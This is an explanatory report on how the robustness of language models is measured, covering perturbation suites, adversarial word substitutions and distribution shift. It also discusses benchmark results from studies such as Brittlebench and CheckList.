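# Perturbation tests, adversarial attacks and distribution shift as measures of robustness in language models

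## What does it mean for a language model to be robust?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words and can then classify texts, answer questions or write. Its robustness is the degree to which it keeps giving correct answers when its input changes. The change may be a misspelling, a rewording chosen to mislead the model, or a shift to texts from a source that its training data did not cover. Researchers study robustness both in models fine-tuned for one task (trained further on labelled examples of it) and in general-purpose models, which receive each task as a written instruction called a prompt.

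Much of the evidence comes from a few standard tasks. In sentiment classification, the model labels the opinion in a text, often a film review, as positive or negative. In natural language inference, it labels a pair of sentences by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. In question answering, it answers a question, often from an accompanying passage.

### The common frame

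*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) defines robustness as a model's performance on test examples from a different population than its training examples. The training population might be all the reviews on a film site, each with its correct label. This definition is broad enough for most of the literature. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) similarly treats robustness research as the study of what happens when the mix of input texts changes.

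The definition does not specify where the other population comes from, and the kinds of test differ in where they get it. Four quantities make this difference precise. In each, the bracket [f(x) = y] is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, so its average is an accuracy.

| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | average, over (x, y) from D, of [f(x) = y] |
| Perturbation accuracy | average, over (x, y) from D and over random edits t from T, of [f(t(x)) = y] |
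| Adversarial accuracy | average, over (x, y) from D, of the minimum of [f(x′) = y] over all allowed x′ near x |
| Shifted accuracy | average, over (x, y) from D′, of [f(x) = y] |

T is a set of edits that the tester fixes in advance, with a rule for drawing from it, and t(x) is the text x after edit t. The "allowed x′ near x" are all the variants of x that the tester accepts as fair, such as every version that replaces words with close synonyms. D′ is a new population of texts with their own correct answers. The first three definitions are accuracy versions of error measures that *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) sets out in one notation.

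If a model correctly labels the film review "She has made one of the best films of the year" as positive, the review contributes 1 to its clean accuracy. A program then makes twenty copies of the review, each with a different random typo, such as "yaer" for "year". If the model labels nineteen of the twenty copies positive, the review contributes 0.95 to its perturbation accuracy.

To measure adversarial accuracy, testers search for a variant of the review that the model misclassifies. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives "delivered" for "made" and "movies" for "films" as examples of swaps that can fool a sentiment classifier. If "delivered" flips the prediction here, the minimum score across the variants is 0, and the review adds nothing to adversarial accuracy, however many other variants the model classifies correctly. Shifted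 accuracy uses different texts, such as "This kettle boils in a minute and has never leaked", which is also positive but shares almost no vocabulary with film criticism.

*Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) describes robustness as the degree to which the output "remains stable or correct", but stability and correctness are different properties. A classifier that answers "positive" to everything is perfectly stable under every edit, yet on a test set with equal numbers of good and bad reviews, its accuracy is 50% before and after. An invariance test, which passes whenever the prediction stays the same after an edit, would give this classifier a perfect score. All four quantities in the table count correct answers, so they don't reward stability alone.

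### When the correct answer survives the edit

The second and third formulas compare the model's answer on an edited text with y, the correct answer for the original. This comparison is fair only if the edit is label-preserving, meaning that it leaves the correct answer unchanged. That assumption is fairly safe for images, because an attacker can fool a model with changes too small for a person to see. A changed word is visible, however, and as Wang and colleagues point out, edits to text are usually required to preserve meaning, which is much harder to check than the size of a change in pixels.

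Whether an edit preserves the label also depends on the task. Replacing "dog" with "poodle" rarely affects the sentiment of a review. In natural language inference, the premise "A dog is running" entails "An animal is running", and it still does after "dog" is replaced with "poodle" in the premise. But if the premise is "A dog is running in the park" and the hypothesis is "A dog is outside", making the same replacement in the hypothesis changes the correct label from entailment to neutral, because the premise doesn't specify the breed.

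An edit can also preserve the label without preserving the meaning. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage in a question-answering task, for example, changes what the passage means but not the answer to the question. Wang and colleagues separate the two ideas for this reason. They also report that an examination of existing perturbation methods found that a significant portion of the edited examples no longer had their original labels or left human raters in strong disagreement about them. On such examples, the formula counts correct answers as errors. A low score can therefore result from a fragile model or from careless edits, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

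Some tests change the input so that the correct answer changes too. If "best" becomes "worst" in the film review, a good model should switch to "negative". *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a benchmark that scores many models on a common set of tasks, includes these tests, which it calls equivariance tests, as well as invariance tests, where the answer should stay the same. Its equivariance tests use contrast sets, which are groups of nearly identical items with different correct answers. They cover only two of its datasets because people have to write such items by hand. The benchmark also leaves long-form generation out of its invariance tests, since it is hard to specify how the reference answer should change when the correct output is a whole paragraph.

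### The one inequality

Perturbation accuracy and adversarial accuracy both use edited versions of texts from D, and this is enough to put them in order. Suppose that every edit in T produces one of the allowed variants. Take a single example (x, y). The minimum of [f(x′) = y] over all allowed variants is no larger than its value at any particular variant, so for every edit t in T:

minimum over allowed x′ of [f(x′) = y] ≤ [f(t(x)) = y]

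The left side does not depend on t. Averaging both sides over the random edits therefore leaves the left side as it was and turns the right side into the example's contribution to perturbation accuracy. Averaging once more, over all examples in D, gives the result:

**adversarial accuracy ≤ perturbation accuracy**

The same argument applies to clean accuracy if the unedited text counts as one of its own allowed variants, which it normally does. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) states that the error under worst-case edits is never below the ordinary error, and that the two are equal when no edits are allowed. Perturbation accuracy can be higher or lower than clean accuracy, because a typo can corrupt the one word that was misleading the model and so correct its answer. Random edits usually lower accuracy in practice, but this is only an empirical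 observation.

Adversarial accuracy can be almost 100 percentage points lower than perturbation accuracy. If each review has 1,000 equally likely variants and the model fails on exactly one of them, perturbation accuracy is 99.9% and adversarial accuracy is zero. Which figure describes the model more fairly depends on whether anyone is searching for the variant that fails.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* uses a measure between the two. It applies a fixed list of mild edits, such as changes of capitalisation and common misspellings, and scores the model on its worst result for each item. This score is at most the average over the list and at least the worst case over any larger set that contains the list. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, define a family of measures that covers the whole range using a parameter q. Setting q = 1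 gives the average over random perturbations, and larger values give more weight to the worst ones. Robey and colleagues instead allow a tolerance, so that an item fails only if more than a chosen share of its perturbations lead to an error. With a tolerance of 1%, the imaginary model above would pass on every review. Their experiments used image datasets, but the definition also applies to text.

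True adversarial accuracy can't be measured by checking every allowed variant, as the minimum in the formula requires, because there are too many. If each word has eight possible substitutes, or nine choices including the original, then 33 such words give more than 10³¹ combinations. Jia and colleagues report about that many for the median film review in IMDB, a standard dataset for sentiment classification. Checking 10³¹ variants of a single review at a billion per second would take about 300 trillion years.

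Testers instead report the accuracy that remains after a particular search for variants that fool the model. The search can miss such variants, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy. A weak search may even produce an adversarial accuracy above the perturbation accuracy, but this doesn't contradict the inequality, which holds for the true values. Jia and colleagues computed limits on how much any combination of substitutions could change the model's output. For some items, these limits prove that no allowed variant can fool the model. Items without this proof may also be safe, so the share of items with it is a lower bound on the true adversarial accuracy.

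### Why shifted accuracy stands apart

Shifted accuracy has no comparable link to the other two measures. Perturbation accuracy and adversarial accuracy depend only on how the model answers film reviews and their edited variants. If the shift is to reviews of kitchen appliances, shifted accuracy depends only on how the model answers those reviews. If no text belongs to both groups, every answer in the second could change without changing any in the first, so shifted accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100% without affecting the other two.

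A model can withstand adversarial attacks and still fail under distribution shift, or the reverse. Suppose one model has learned to treat "predictable" as a complaint, and recognises the word under any misspelling and in any synonym. Its adversarial accuracy on film reviews could be perfect, but it would still misjudge a review that praises a toaster for being predictable. Suppose another model looks only for the exact strings "great" and "terrible". If every film and kettle review uses one of these words, correctly spelled, the model scores 100% on both sets. But a single typo in the right place makes it misclassify any review, so its adversarial accuracy is zero.

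If D and D′ overlap, adversarial accuracy on D can give a weak lower bound on clean accuracy on D′. Suppose D is a population of reviews, and D′ is the 10% of them written by one group of users. If adversarial accuracy on D is 95%, clean accuracy on D is at least 95%, so the model misclassifies at most 5% of all reviews. Those errors could all fall within the group, so its accuracy is only guaranteed to be at least 50%. For a group that wrote 5% or less of the reviews, there is no guarantee.

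*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* measured neither adversarial robustness nor robustness to distribution shift, because each posed a different practical problem. An adversarial attack requires many queries to the model, each depending on the answers to the last, which was impractical across so many models. To test for distribution shift, evaluators need labels showing which population each text belongs to, and they need to know what the model was trained on. This is easy to establish for a classifier trained on film reviews. But the training data for a general-purpose model includes much of the public web and is often undisclosed, so an outsider may be unable to tell whether a given kind of text, such as kettle reviews, is new to the model.

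### Where researchers draw the lines

These quantities are clear enough, but papers name them inconsistently. Kumar and Mishra complain that the lack of standard definitions makes studies hard to compare, and surveys do classify misspellings differently. Wang and colleagues count edits made by a program, including typos, as "adversarial attacks", even if nobody searched for edits that harm the model's performance. They put grammatical errors made by real writers under natural distribution shift. Li and colleagues also place character edits under adversarial robustness, but they treat adversarial robustness as one of three branches of out-of-distribution evaluation, alongside changes of domain and tests for dataset biases. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial robustness in terms of intentionally manipulated prompts,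 yet includes ordinary users' spelling and grammar mistakes. Its out-of-distribution category includes hallucination, the production of false or unfounded statements. Kumar and Mishra list seven dimensions of robustness and give noisy input its own heading, separate from attacks, prompt wording and out-of-distribution data.

Recent work has started to distinguish adversarial from non-adversarial robustness. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) uses "non-adversarial" for a model's resistance to changes in a prompt that preserve its meaning. The EU's AI Act divides the subject differently. According to *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Article 15(4) covers errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, while Article 15(5) treats adversarial attacks as a cybersecurity issue.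 A developer could therefore meet the Act's robustness requirement without showing that its model resists adversarial attacks, which is what many researchers mean by robustness.

Some of these differences are only about classification, but there is also a substantive disagreement about what robustness should cover. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that researchers took the adversarial notion of robustness from work on images, and that it covers too narrow a range of linguistic phenomena. They want a "semantic robustness" closer to what people mean by being faithful to a text. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) cites a much broader definition from an existing standard for neural networks, which describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, something no finite test could establish.

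Perturbation tests and adversarial attacks can both reasonably be described as distribution shift, but the shared label hides a difference that matters when ranking models. If a program inserts typos into every film review, the output is a new population of texts, and perturbation accuracy is accuracy on that population. An attack also produces a new population, but a different one for each model, because the search keeps whatever texts that model misclassifies. Two classifiers with adversarial accuracies of 40% and 60% have therefore generally failed on different texts, whereas two classifiers given the same typo test are scored on the same texts.

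This report therefore classifies tests by how their text is produced. A perturbation suite applies a fixed set of automatic edits, regardless of how the model responds. An adversarial attack searches for an allowed edit that produces a wrong answer, guided by the model's responses or its gradients (internal signals that show which input changes would raise its error). In a distribution shift, the texts come from another population, such as a different source, period or group of writers. For example, the typo "yaer" belongs to a perturbation suite if a program inserted it at random, to an attack if a search picked it because it caused a wrong answer, and to a distribution shift if it came with a batch of reviews from people who type in a hurry.

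Testing a model on texts that an attack found against a different model is a borderline case, because no attack has searched for texts that make the tested model fail. If the reused texts are all allowed variants, the tested model's accuracy on them is only an upper bound on its true adversarial accuracy, and possibly a very loose one.

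## How is a perturbation suite built and scored?

A perturbation suite begins with a benchmark, a set of test items with known correct answers. The tester chooses a list of edits and how heavily to apply each one, and a program makes edited copies of every item. The tester then checks that the copies still have the same correct answers, runs the model on the original and edited items, and compares its answers item by item. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) carry out all of these steps in *Brittlebench*, using fifteen edits on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from many subjects.

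Multiple-choice questions suit this kind of test because a program can mark them. In Brittlebench, the model may reason at length, but it has to put its chosen letter between two tags, and only that letter is scored. The model's accuracy on the unedited questions also has to be well above chance, so that it has room to fall. Guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so a model that starts at 30% can drop by only about 5 points, however badly the edits affect it.

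The tester must also decide which part of an item to edit. Tran's (2026) *perturber*, a catalogue of 68 reusable edits, gives examples that change only the question and leave every character of the answer options unchanged.

### Edits at four levels

Moradi and Samwald built fourteen edits that imitate ordinary noise in text, seven to characters and seven to words, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021). The first two examples in the table are theirs. The paraphrase comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), and the last row applies Brittlebench's default padding to another of Moradi and Samwald's questions.

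| Level | Edit | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Swap two neighbouring letters | What is the primary language in Iceland? | What is the primary lnaguage in Iceland? |
| Word | Replace words with synonyms | A question about a "precious stone" | The same question about a "valued rock" |
| Sentence | Paraphrase | Can I gain weight from not eating enough? | Do you think I can gain weight from not eating enough? |
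| Prompt format | Add five quotation marks at each end | How many hearts does an octopus have? | """""How many hearts does an octopus have?""""" |

Other character edits insert, delete or double a letter, or replace it with a neighbouring one on the keyboard. At word level, a program can delete or repeat a word, change the tense of a verb or shuffle a few consecutive words. Sentence edits usually need another model. Brittlebench has GPT-4o write three paraphrases of each question, one with new vocabulary, one with new grammar and one with no restrictions. Format edits change only the layout, for example by replacing the numbers in a list with dashes. Brittlebench also adds material around the question, such as a persona for the model to adopt or an emotional appeal.

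Layout can affect the answer because a language model processes text as tokens, which are chunks such as a common word or a fragment of a rare one, rather than directly as letters or words. One edit in Tran's catalogue replaces the Latin letter "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, which changes the sequence of tokens without any difference a reader can see. Tran found cases where a doubled space, which lengthens the sequence, turned a correct answer wrong, and others where swapping one easily confused word for another did so with no change in length.

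Severity varies widely between studies, even for edits with the same name. Moradi and Samwald allow one edit per text in their main results, and they repeat the experiments with up to four. By default, Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, so a 20-word question will have about ten misspelled words. Both test "typos", but their scores are not comparable. Tran makes the same complaint and proposes a shared catalogue with one fixed definition for each edit. Each random edit also takes a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so that every model receives the same typos.

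An edit may also be more or less severe than requested. For example, a program asked for a drastic rewording may return a sentence that has hardly changed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) grades seven families of edits on five levels of severity, and classifies each test by its measured severity rather than the requested level. Testers who combine edits must also choose their order, which can affect the result. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld".

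### From CheckList to general-purpose benchmarks

In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a method and tool that borrows from software testing. It examines only the model's inputs and outputs, and uses three types of test.

A minimum functionality test is a large set of simple, labelled examples that test one skill. To test negation, the tester writes a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" and a list of words for each gap. A program then generates a sentence for every combination of words, such as "I didn't love the food". Three negations, ten verbs and twenty things would give 600 sentences. The score is the failure rate, which is the share of sentences the model gets wrong.

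One of CheckList's invariance tests replaces a city name in a tweet addressed to an airline, which should not affect the tweet's predicted sentiment. A directional expectation test specifies how the prediction should change. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive, and CheckList counts a failure if the positive score rises by more than 0.1. The expected result can also be a new label. If two questions about the population of England are duplicates, changing "England" to "Turkey" in one of them should change the predicted label to "not duplicates".

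Invariance and directional tests don't need labelled data, so Ribeiro and colleagues could run them on unlabelled tweets. However, as *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) points out in adapting CheckList's edits to large language models, these tests check the relation between two outputs, not whether either is correct. If an edit preserves the correct label, a failed invariance test proves that at least one of the two answers is wrong. A pass is weaker evidence, because the model could give the same wrong answer both times.

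Templates take effort to write and may cover only a narrow range of language. Moradi and Samwald therefore applied their edits automatically to existing datasets, including film reviews and news stories. They called the edits non-adversarial because they wanted to simulate the noise in everyday use. They regarded adversarial edits as worst cases that rarely occur there.

*TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides a much larger collection, with 20 general edits and 60 for particular tasks. The general edits include imitating the errors of software that reads scanned pages, and translating a sentence into another language and back. One edit for sentiment classification adds a film summary to a review. TextFlint also offers adversarial attacks, which are run separately and need prediction scores from the model under test. The ordinary edits are made without querying the model.

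*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* extended these methods to general-purpose models in 2022, using mild edits to test them on text classification, question answering and information retrieval (finding the documents that answer a query).

### Contrast sets

A suite made entirely of label-preserving edits cannot detect a model that ignores changes it should notice. Contrast sets cover this case. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines them using a measure of distance between texts, d, and a limit, ε. Around an item x lie all the texts x′ with d(x, x′) < ε, each with its own correct label y′. A contrast set C(x) is any sample of these labelled texts. The model passes only if it labels every one of them correctly:

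consistency on C(x) = 1 if f(x′) = y′ for every (x′, y′) in C(x), and 0 otherwise

If a classifier labels the reviews "The plot is predictable, but I was never bored" and "The plot is predictable, and I was always bored" both negative because of the word "predictable", it gets one right. Its accuracy on the pair is 50% and its consistency is zero.

A model's consistency score is normally lower than its accuracy, because the model must get every item in a set right. If a model answers 90% of items correctly and its errors are independent, it gets all the items in a set of four right only 66% of the time. A low consistency score shows a particular weakness near the boundary only if it is lower than independent errors would produce.

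The formal definition doesn't require the labels in a set to differ. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* adds that requirement for its own tests, because some edited items for BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, have the same answer as the original.

### Checking that the answer survives

The risk that an edit makes the original label invalid depends heavily on the type of edit. In a user study by Moradi and Samwald, 20 participants compared edited texts with the originals. For character edits, repeated words and changes to verb number or tense, they judged 94% of the edited texts to be understandable and to have the same meaning. For deleted words, synonyms, negation and changed word order, they judged only 39% to be meaningful and consistent with the original label. Another 12% needed a different label, and 49% no longer made sense.

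Moradi and Samwald had three annotators check the deletion, synonym and negation items in their main experiments. The annotators corrected labels or discarded items until they had 200 usable ones for each dataset, which took about a minute per item. They did not filter the word-order items, although word order was among the riskier edits in the user study. The models' scores on that edit may therefore include failures on texts that no longer made sense.

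To help filter edited texts, Gui and colleagues used automatic measures, including the proportion of words changed and the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, assigned to the sentence. They also collected human ratings of how plausible and grammatical the edited texts were. These checks catch garbled sentences, but a fluent edit can still change the correct answer. For example, deleting "not" from "I would not recommend this film" changes one word and leaves a grammatical sentence, but it reverses the opinion.

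Brittlebench directly checks whether an edited question has the same expected answer and still contains the information needed to reach it. Romanou and colleagues applied this test to the four word-level edits they considered most likely to do damage: typos, splitting words, merging words and deleting stopwords (common words such as "of" and "to"). They used GPT-5 to judge 100 samples for each combination of six benchmarks and four edits, 2,400 in all. It marked five as failures and the other 99.8% as keeping the crucial information. Typical failures came from splitting up a phrase like "greater than" or deleting a small word that linked two quantities.

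To check the judge, three expert annotators labelled 35 samples for each combination. They agreed with each other 89% of the time and with the judge 94% of the time. These figures fit poorly with a failure rate of 0.2%. Since the judge passed nearly everything, most of the 6% of cases where it disagreed with the annotators must be ones they rejected. The annotators would therefore put the failure rate at several per cent, assuming that both figures describe the same yes-or-no decision on similar samples. Invalid edits could explain at most 0.2 points of an accuracy drop if the judge is right, but up to about 6 points if the annotators are.

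Romanou and colleagues checked paraphrases separately by having three annotators rate them on a five-point scale. They mixed in some deliberately poor paraphrases to check that the annotators used the whole scale. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. Padding needed no such human check because it does not change the words of the question.

Tran asked a different judge, Llama-3.3-70B, whether each edited text meant the same as the original. The judge accepted every padding and formatting edit, but only 74% of the word-level ones. Those rates are rough because the test used just six original texts. The stricter question also explains some of the gap with Brittlebench. A persona or an urgent appeal before a question can change the overall message without changing the answer, and Tran's judge often rejected such additions.

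### From two sets of answers to a score

After running the model on the original and edited items, the tester can sort every item by what happened to its answer. Let a be the share that went from right to wrong, b the share that went from wrong to right, and c the share that went from one wrong answer to another. Then:

drop in accuracy = a − b

share of predictions that flip = a + b + c

The drop in accuracy can hide most of the changes in a model's answers. Suppose an edit turns 25 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 25 others from wrong to right. Accuracy stays the same, but at least 5% of the predictions have changed. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", had almost no net effect on the accuracy of any model tested but changed around fifty answers on each. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports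 two versions of its measure, one in which gains and losses cancel and one in which they add up. A large gap between the two indicates that the edits are correcting some answers and making others wrong.

Comparing the same items before and after editing also reduces statistical noise. Suppose that 4% of 1,000 items go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right. Accuracy drops by 3 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.7 points. If the tester had used 1,000 new items for the edited run, and the model's clean accuracy was 80%, the standard error would be about 1.8 points, because the two sets might differ in difficulty by chance. A 3-point drop would then be much harder to distinguish from sampling error.

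Most suites use several edits and have to combine the results. Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 80%, and three kinds of padding change this to 76%, 79% and 82%. The mean drop is 1 point and the worst drop is 4 points. Brittlebench reports the worst drop for each group of edits. It also reports the range between the best and worst results, which is 6 points here. A group with more edits has more chances to produce a bad result, so its worst drop tends to be larger even if its edits are no more harmful on average. Brittlebench's word-level group contains six edits, and each of its other groups contains three.

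The worst drop for a group also differs from the worst case in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, which scores each item on its worst version. If a typo test changes 5% of the answers from right to wrong and a spacing test does the same to a different 5%, the worst drop for the group is 5 points. Scoring each item on its worst version gives a drop of 10 points, because either edit is enough to fail an item.

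### Splitting the variance

Brittlebench's main score measures how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let Y be 1 when the model answers a particular version of an item correctly, and 0 otherwise. The variance of Y over all items and wordings splits into two parts:

**Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt**

V_item is the variance of the items' average scores. It is large when the model reliably gets some items right and others wrong. V_prompt is the average variance within an item. It is large when the model gets the same item right under some wordings and wrong under others. The two add up to the total variance of the scores, by the law of total variance.

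Suppose a tester writes five wordings of each of four items, and the model answers 5, 0, 4 and 2 of them correctly. If p is the share of an item's wordings that the model answers correctly, the variance within that item is p(1 − p).

| Item | Correct wordings out of 5 | p | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| D | 2 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
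| Average | 2.75 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The model gets 11 of the 20 wordings right, an overall accuracy of 0.55. The three variances follow:

Var(Y) = 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475

V_item = (0.45² + 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.15²) / 4 = 0.1475

V_prompt = (0 + 0 + 0.16 + 0.24) / 4 = 0.10

The brittleness score is V_prompt divided by the total, 0.10 / 0.2475, or about 40%. Items A and B contribute nothing to V_prompt. The model always gets B wrong, but the score counts consistent failure as a sign of difficulty.

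The brittleness score is a share of the variance, so it can be high even when the model loses little accuracy. Suppose a model always answers nine of ten items correctly and gets the tenth right on half of its wordings. Its accuracy is 95%, so the total variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Only the tenth item's result varies with wording, so V_prompt is 0.25 / 10 = 0.025. The brittleness score is 0.025 / 0.0475, or about 53%. This is higher than in the previous example, although this model is far more accurate and only one of its items is unstable.

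Suppose a weaker model always gets five of the ten items right, always gets four wrong, and gets the last one right half the time. V_prompt is still 0.025, but the total variance is now 0.2475, so the brittleness score is only 10%. The two models are equally sensitive to wording, and their scores differ only because the weaker model always gets four items wrong. A brittleness score should therefore be reported with the accuracy and V_prompt.

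Romanou and colleagues compute a model's overall score by adding up V_prompt across benchmarks and dividing by the sum of the total variances, so benchmarks with more variance count for more. If the four-item and ten-item examples were two benchmarks for one model, its score would be 0.125 / 0.295, or 42%, whereas the simple average of the two scores is about 47%. They also score each benchmark by adding across models, which shows whether the benchmark's results depend more on item difficulty or on wording.

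The score counts only changes between right and wrong answers, so it misses an edit that moves the model from one incorrect option to another. It also depends on the choice of edits. Romanou and colleagues note that a more aggressive set would automatically raise V_prompt, so models' scores are comparable only if they were tested on the same edits.

### What a single run cannot separate

A language model can give different answers to exactly the same prompt, because it often chooses its next token partly at random. The full decomposition therefore has three parts:

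Var(Y) = V_item + V_wording + V_run

V_wording is the variation that the edits cause, and V_run is the variation between repeated runs of the same text. Brittlebench runs each version of each item only once, so its results can't separate the two. Suppose a model answers an item at random, whatever the wording. It will probably be right on some of the five wordings and wrong on others. The two-part formula counts those differences as an effect of the wording, though the model's answers might have varied just as much on five copies of the original.

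For this reason, Romanou and colleagues treat V_prompt as an upper bound on the variance due to their edits alone. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 at a temperature of zero, which removes most of the randomness by making the model favour its most probable next token. Some variation can remain, particularly in commercial models that testers access over the internet. A tester could estimate V_run by running each wording several times and then subtract it, but ten runs of the four-item example would take 200 model calls instead of 20.

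## How much do small changes in wording affect current models?

Small changes in wording usually lower current models' accuracy by a few points, and occasionally by far more. The most alarming figures come from the October 2026 version of Brittlebench and differ from those in the first version. Romanou and colleagues report that meaning-preserving edits lower average accuracy by up to about 21%, that a single edit changes the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases, and that rewording accounts for up to half of the variance in a model's results. The paper's detailed results show smaller effects for most models.

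### How much accuracy the edits cost

The 21% matches the effect of one edit on one model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, averages 43.5% on the unedited questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks. When a program adds five quotation marks at each end of the text, the average falls to 21.9%. The drop is 21.6 percentage points, or half of the model's correct answers. Average losses are much smaller:

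| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean of the worst drops (points) | Mean drop over all 15 edits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 2.58 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0 | 5.13 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 3.57 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 6.63 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 4.60 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 4.23 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 5.72 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 11.45 | 4.7 |

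For the third column, Romanou and colleagues took the worst edit in each of four groups (changes to words, padding, added context and paraphrases) and averaged the four drops. The last column is the plain average of the drops they list for all fifteen edits. Llama 3.1 8B loses more than twice as much as GPT-5 by the first measure, but only slightly more by the second.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that limits how much it reasons before answering. Romanou and colleagues therefore regard its scores as a lower bound on how well it can handle edited questions, and the scores aren't directly comparable with those of Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, and these figures can't be applied to them.

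The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues estimated how much by resampling their six benchmarks. GPT-5's worst drop from changes to words is 9.3 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 17.2), and Claude Opus 4.5's is 6.5 points (4.2 to 10.1). The intervals overlap so much that the six benchmarks give only weak evidence that one model handles misspelled text better than the other.

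Written reasoning slightly reduces the effect of small edits. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on prompts with typos, deleted stopwords and extra spaces, with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps before answering. The edits lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 89.2% without the written steps and from 93.0% to 90.6% with them, so the steps reduced the loss by only 0.4 percentage points. The edits also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as rated by GPT-5, which may be why it offered so little protection.

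The claim about variance needs a similar qualification. Rewording accounts for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. As the previous section explained, these shares also include any variation between repeated runs. The shares exceed half on two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have reached similar levels of competence on these benchmarks and still differ in their sensitivity to wording. That is plausible for MMLU but less so for GPQA. GPQA is hard for small models, and their unstable guesses would also produce a high share.

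### Do the rankings survive?

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* seems to contradict the finding that a single edit usually reorders the models. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks, and tested 34 models on them. The order of the models hardly changed, although most scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved.

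Much of this conflict arises because the two studies measure changes in ranking differently. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open-weight models on each benchmark before and after each edit, and counted any difference in order as a change. If two models score 78.2% and 78.0%, an edit that shifts either score by a fraction of a point can swap them, and the whole ranking then counts as changed.

Lunardi and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau and found values above 0.9 on every benchmark. Tau is the share of pairs of models in the same order in both rankings minus the share in the opposite order, so identical rankings score 1. With 34 models, there are 561 pairs. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.9 means that about 28 of them have swapped order, which is a changed ranking by the Brittlebench criterion.

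Romanou and colleagues also report a graded measure, Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the models' positions in two rankings and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. For paraphrases, it averages 0.84 to 0.89 when the prompt contains no worked examples. With six models, swapping two separate pairs of neighbours gives 0.89. Paraphrases therefore tend to cause a few swaps between neighbouring models, which is much closer to what Lunardi and colleagues found. Padding with newlines (0.63) or quotation marks (0.67) disturbs the order more. Lunardi and colleagues did not test padding, so their stable rankings are not evidence of how it affects the order.

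The agreement in rankings probably also depends on the choice of models. The 34 models in the paraphrase study have average accuracies between 24% and 87%, so many pairs are too far apart for a loss of a few points to reverse their order. The agreement is less reassuring for someone choosing among the top five, whose averages range from 83% to 87%.

Lunardi and colleagues also compared the original ranking with one based on each model's median score over 1,000 samples. Each sample drew one version of every question at random, sometimes the original. Mixing the effects of different paraphrases makes this ranking steadier than one based on a single rewritten test. Brittlebench instead applies the same kind of edit to every question, so its results can show the full effect of an edit that particularly harms one model.

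### Why paraphrases hurt in one study and not the other

The studies also found different effects on accuracy. Lunardi and colleagues report an average accuracy across all models of 54% on both the first and the last paraphrase, while their scores on the original questions average about 59%. The two averages may not cover exactly the same questions, but they suggest a loss of four or five points. In Brittlebench, paraphrasing without worked examples in the prompt lowered the scores of the Qwen3 models and Llama 3.3 70B by at most 1.2 points and raised those of both Llama 3.1 models by about two or three points. GPT-5 lost more, up to 5.7 points.

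The quality of the paraphrases is one possible reason. Those in Brittlebench had passed a human check, while Lunardi and colleagues left manual checks to future work. Two of their instructions to GPT-4o mini could also have changed the task. One was to avoid negations, which is risky for a question that asks which option is *not* true. The other was to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". HellaSwag, one of their benchmarks, gives the model an unfinished passage and asks which continuation fits. If the paraphrase finishes the passage, the correct option may no longer follow from it. However, answers to HellaSwag did not vary unusually often, so the effect may have been small.

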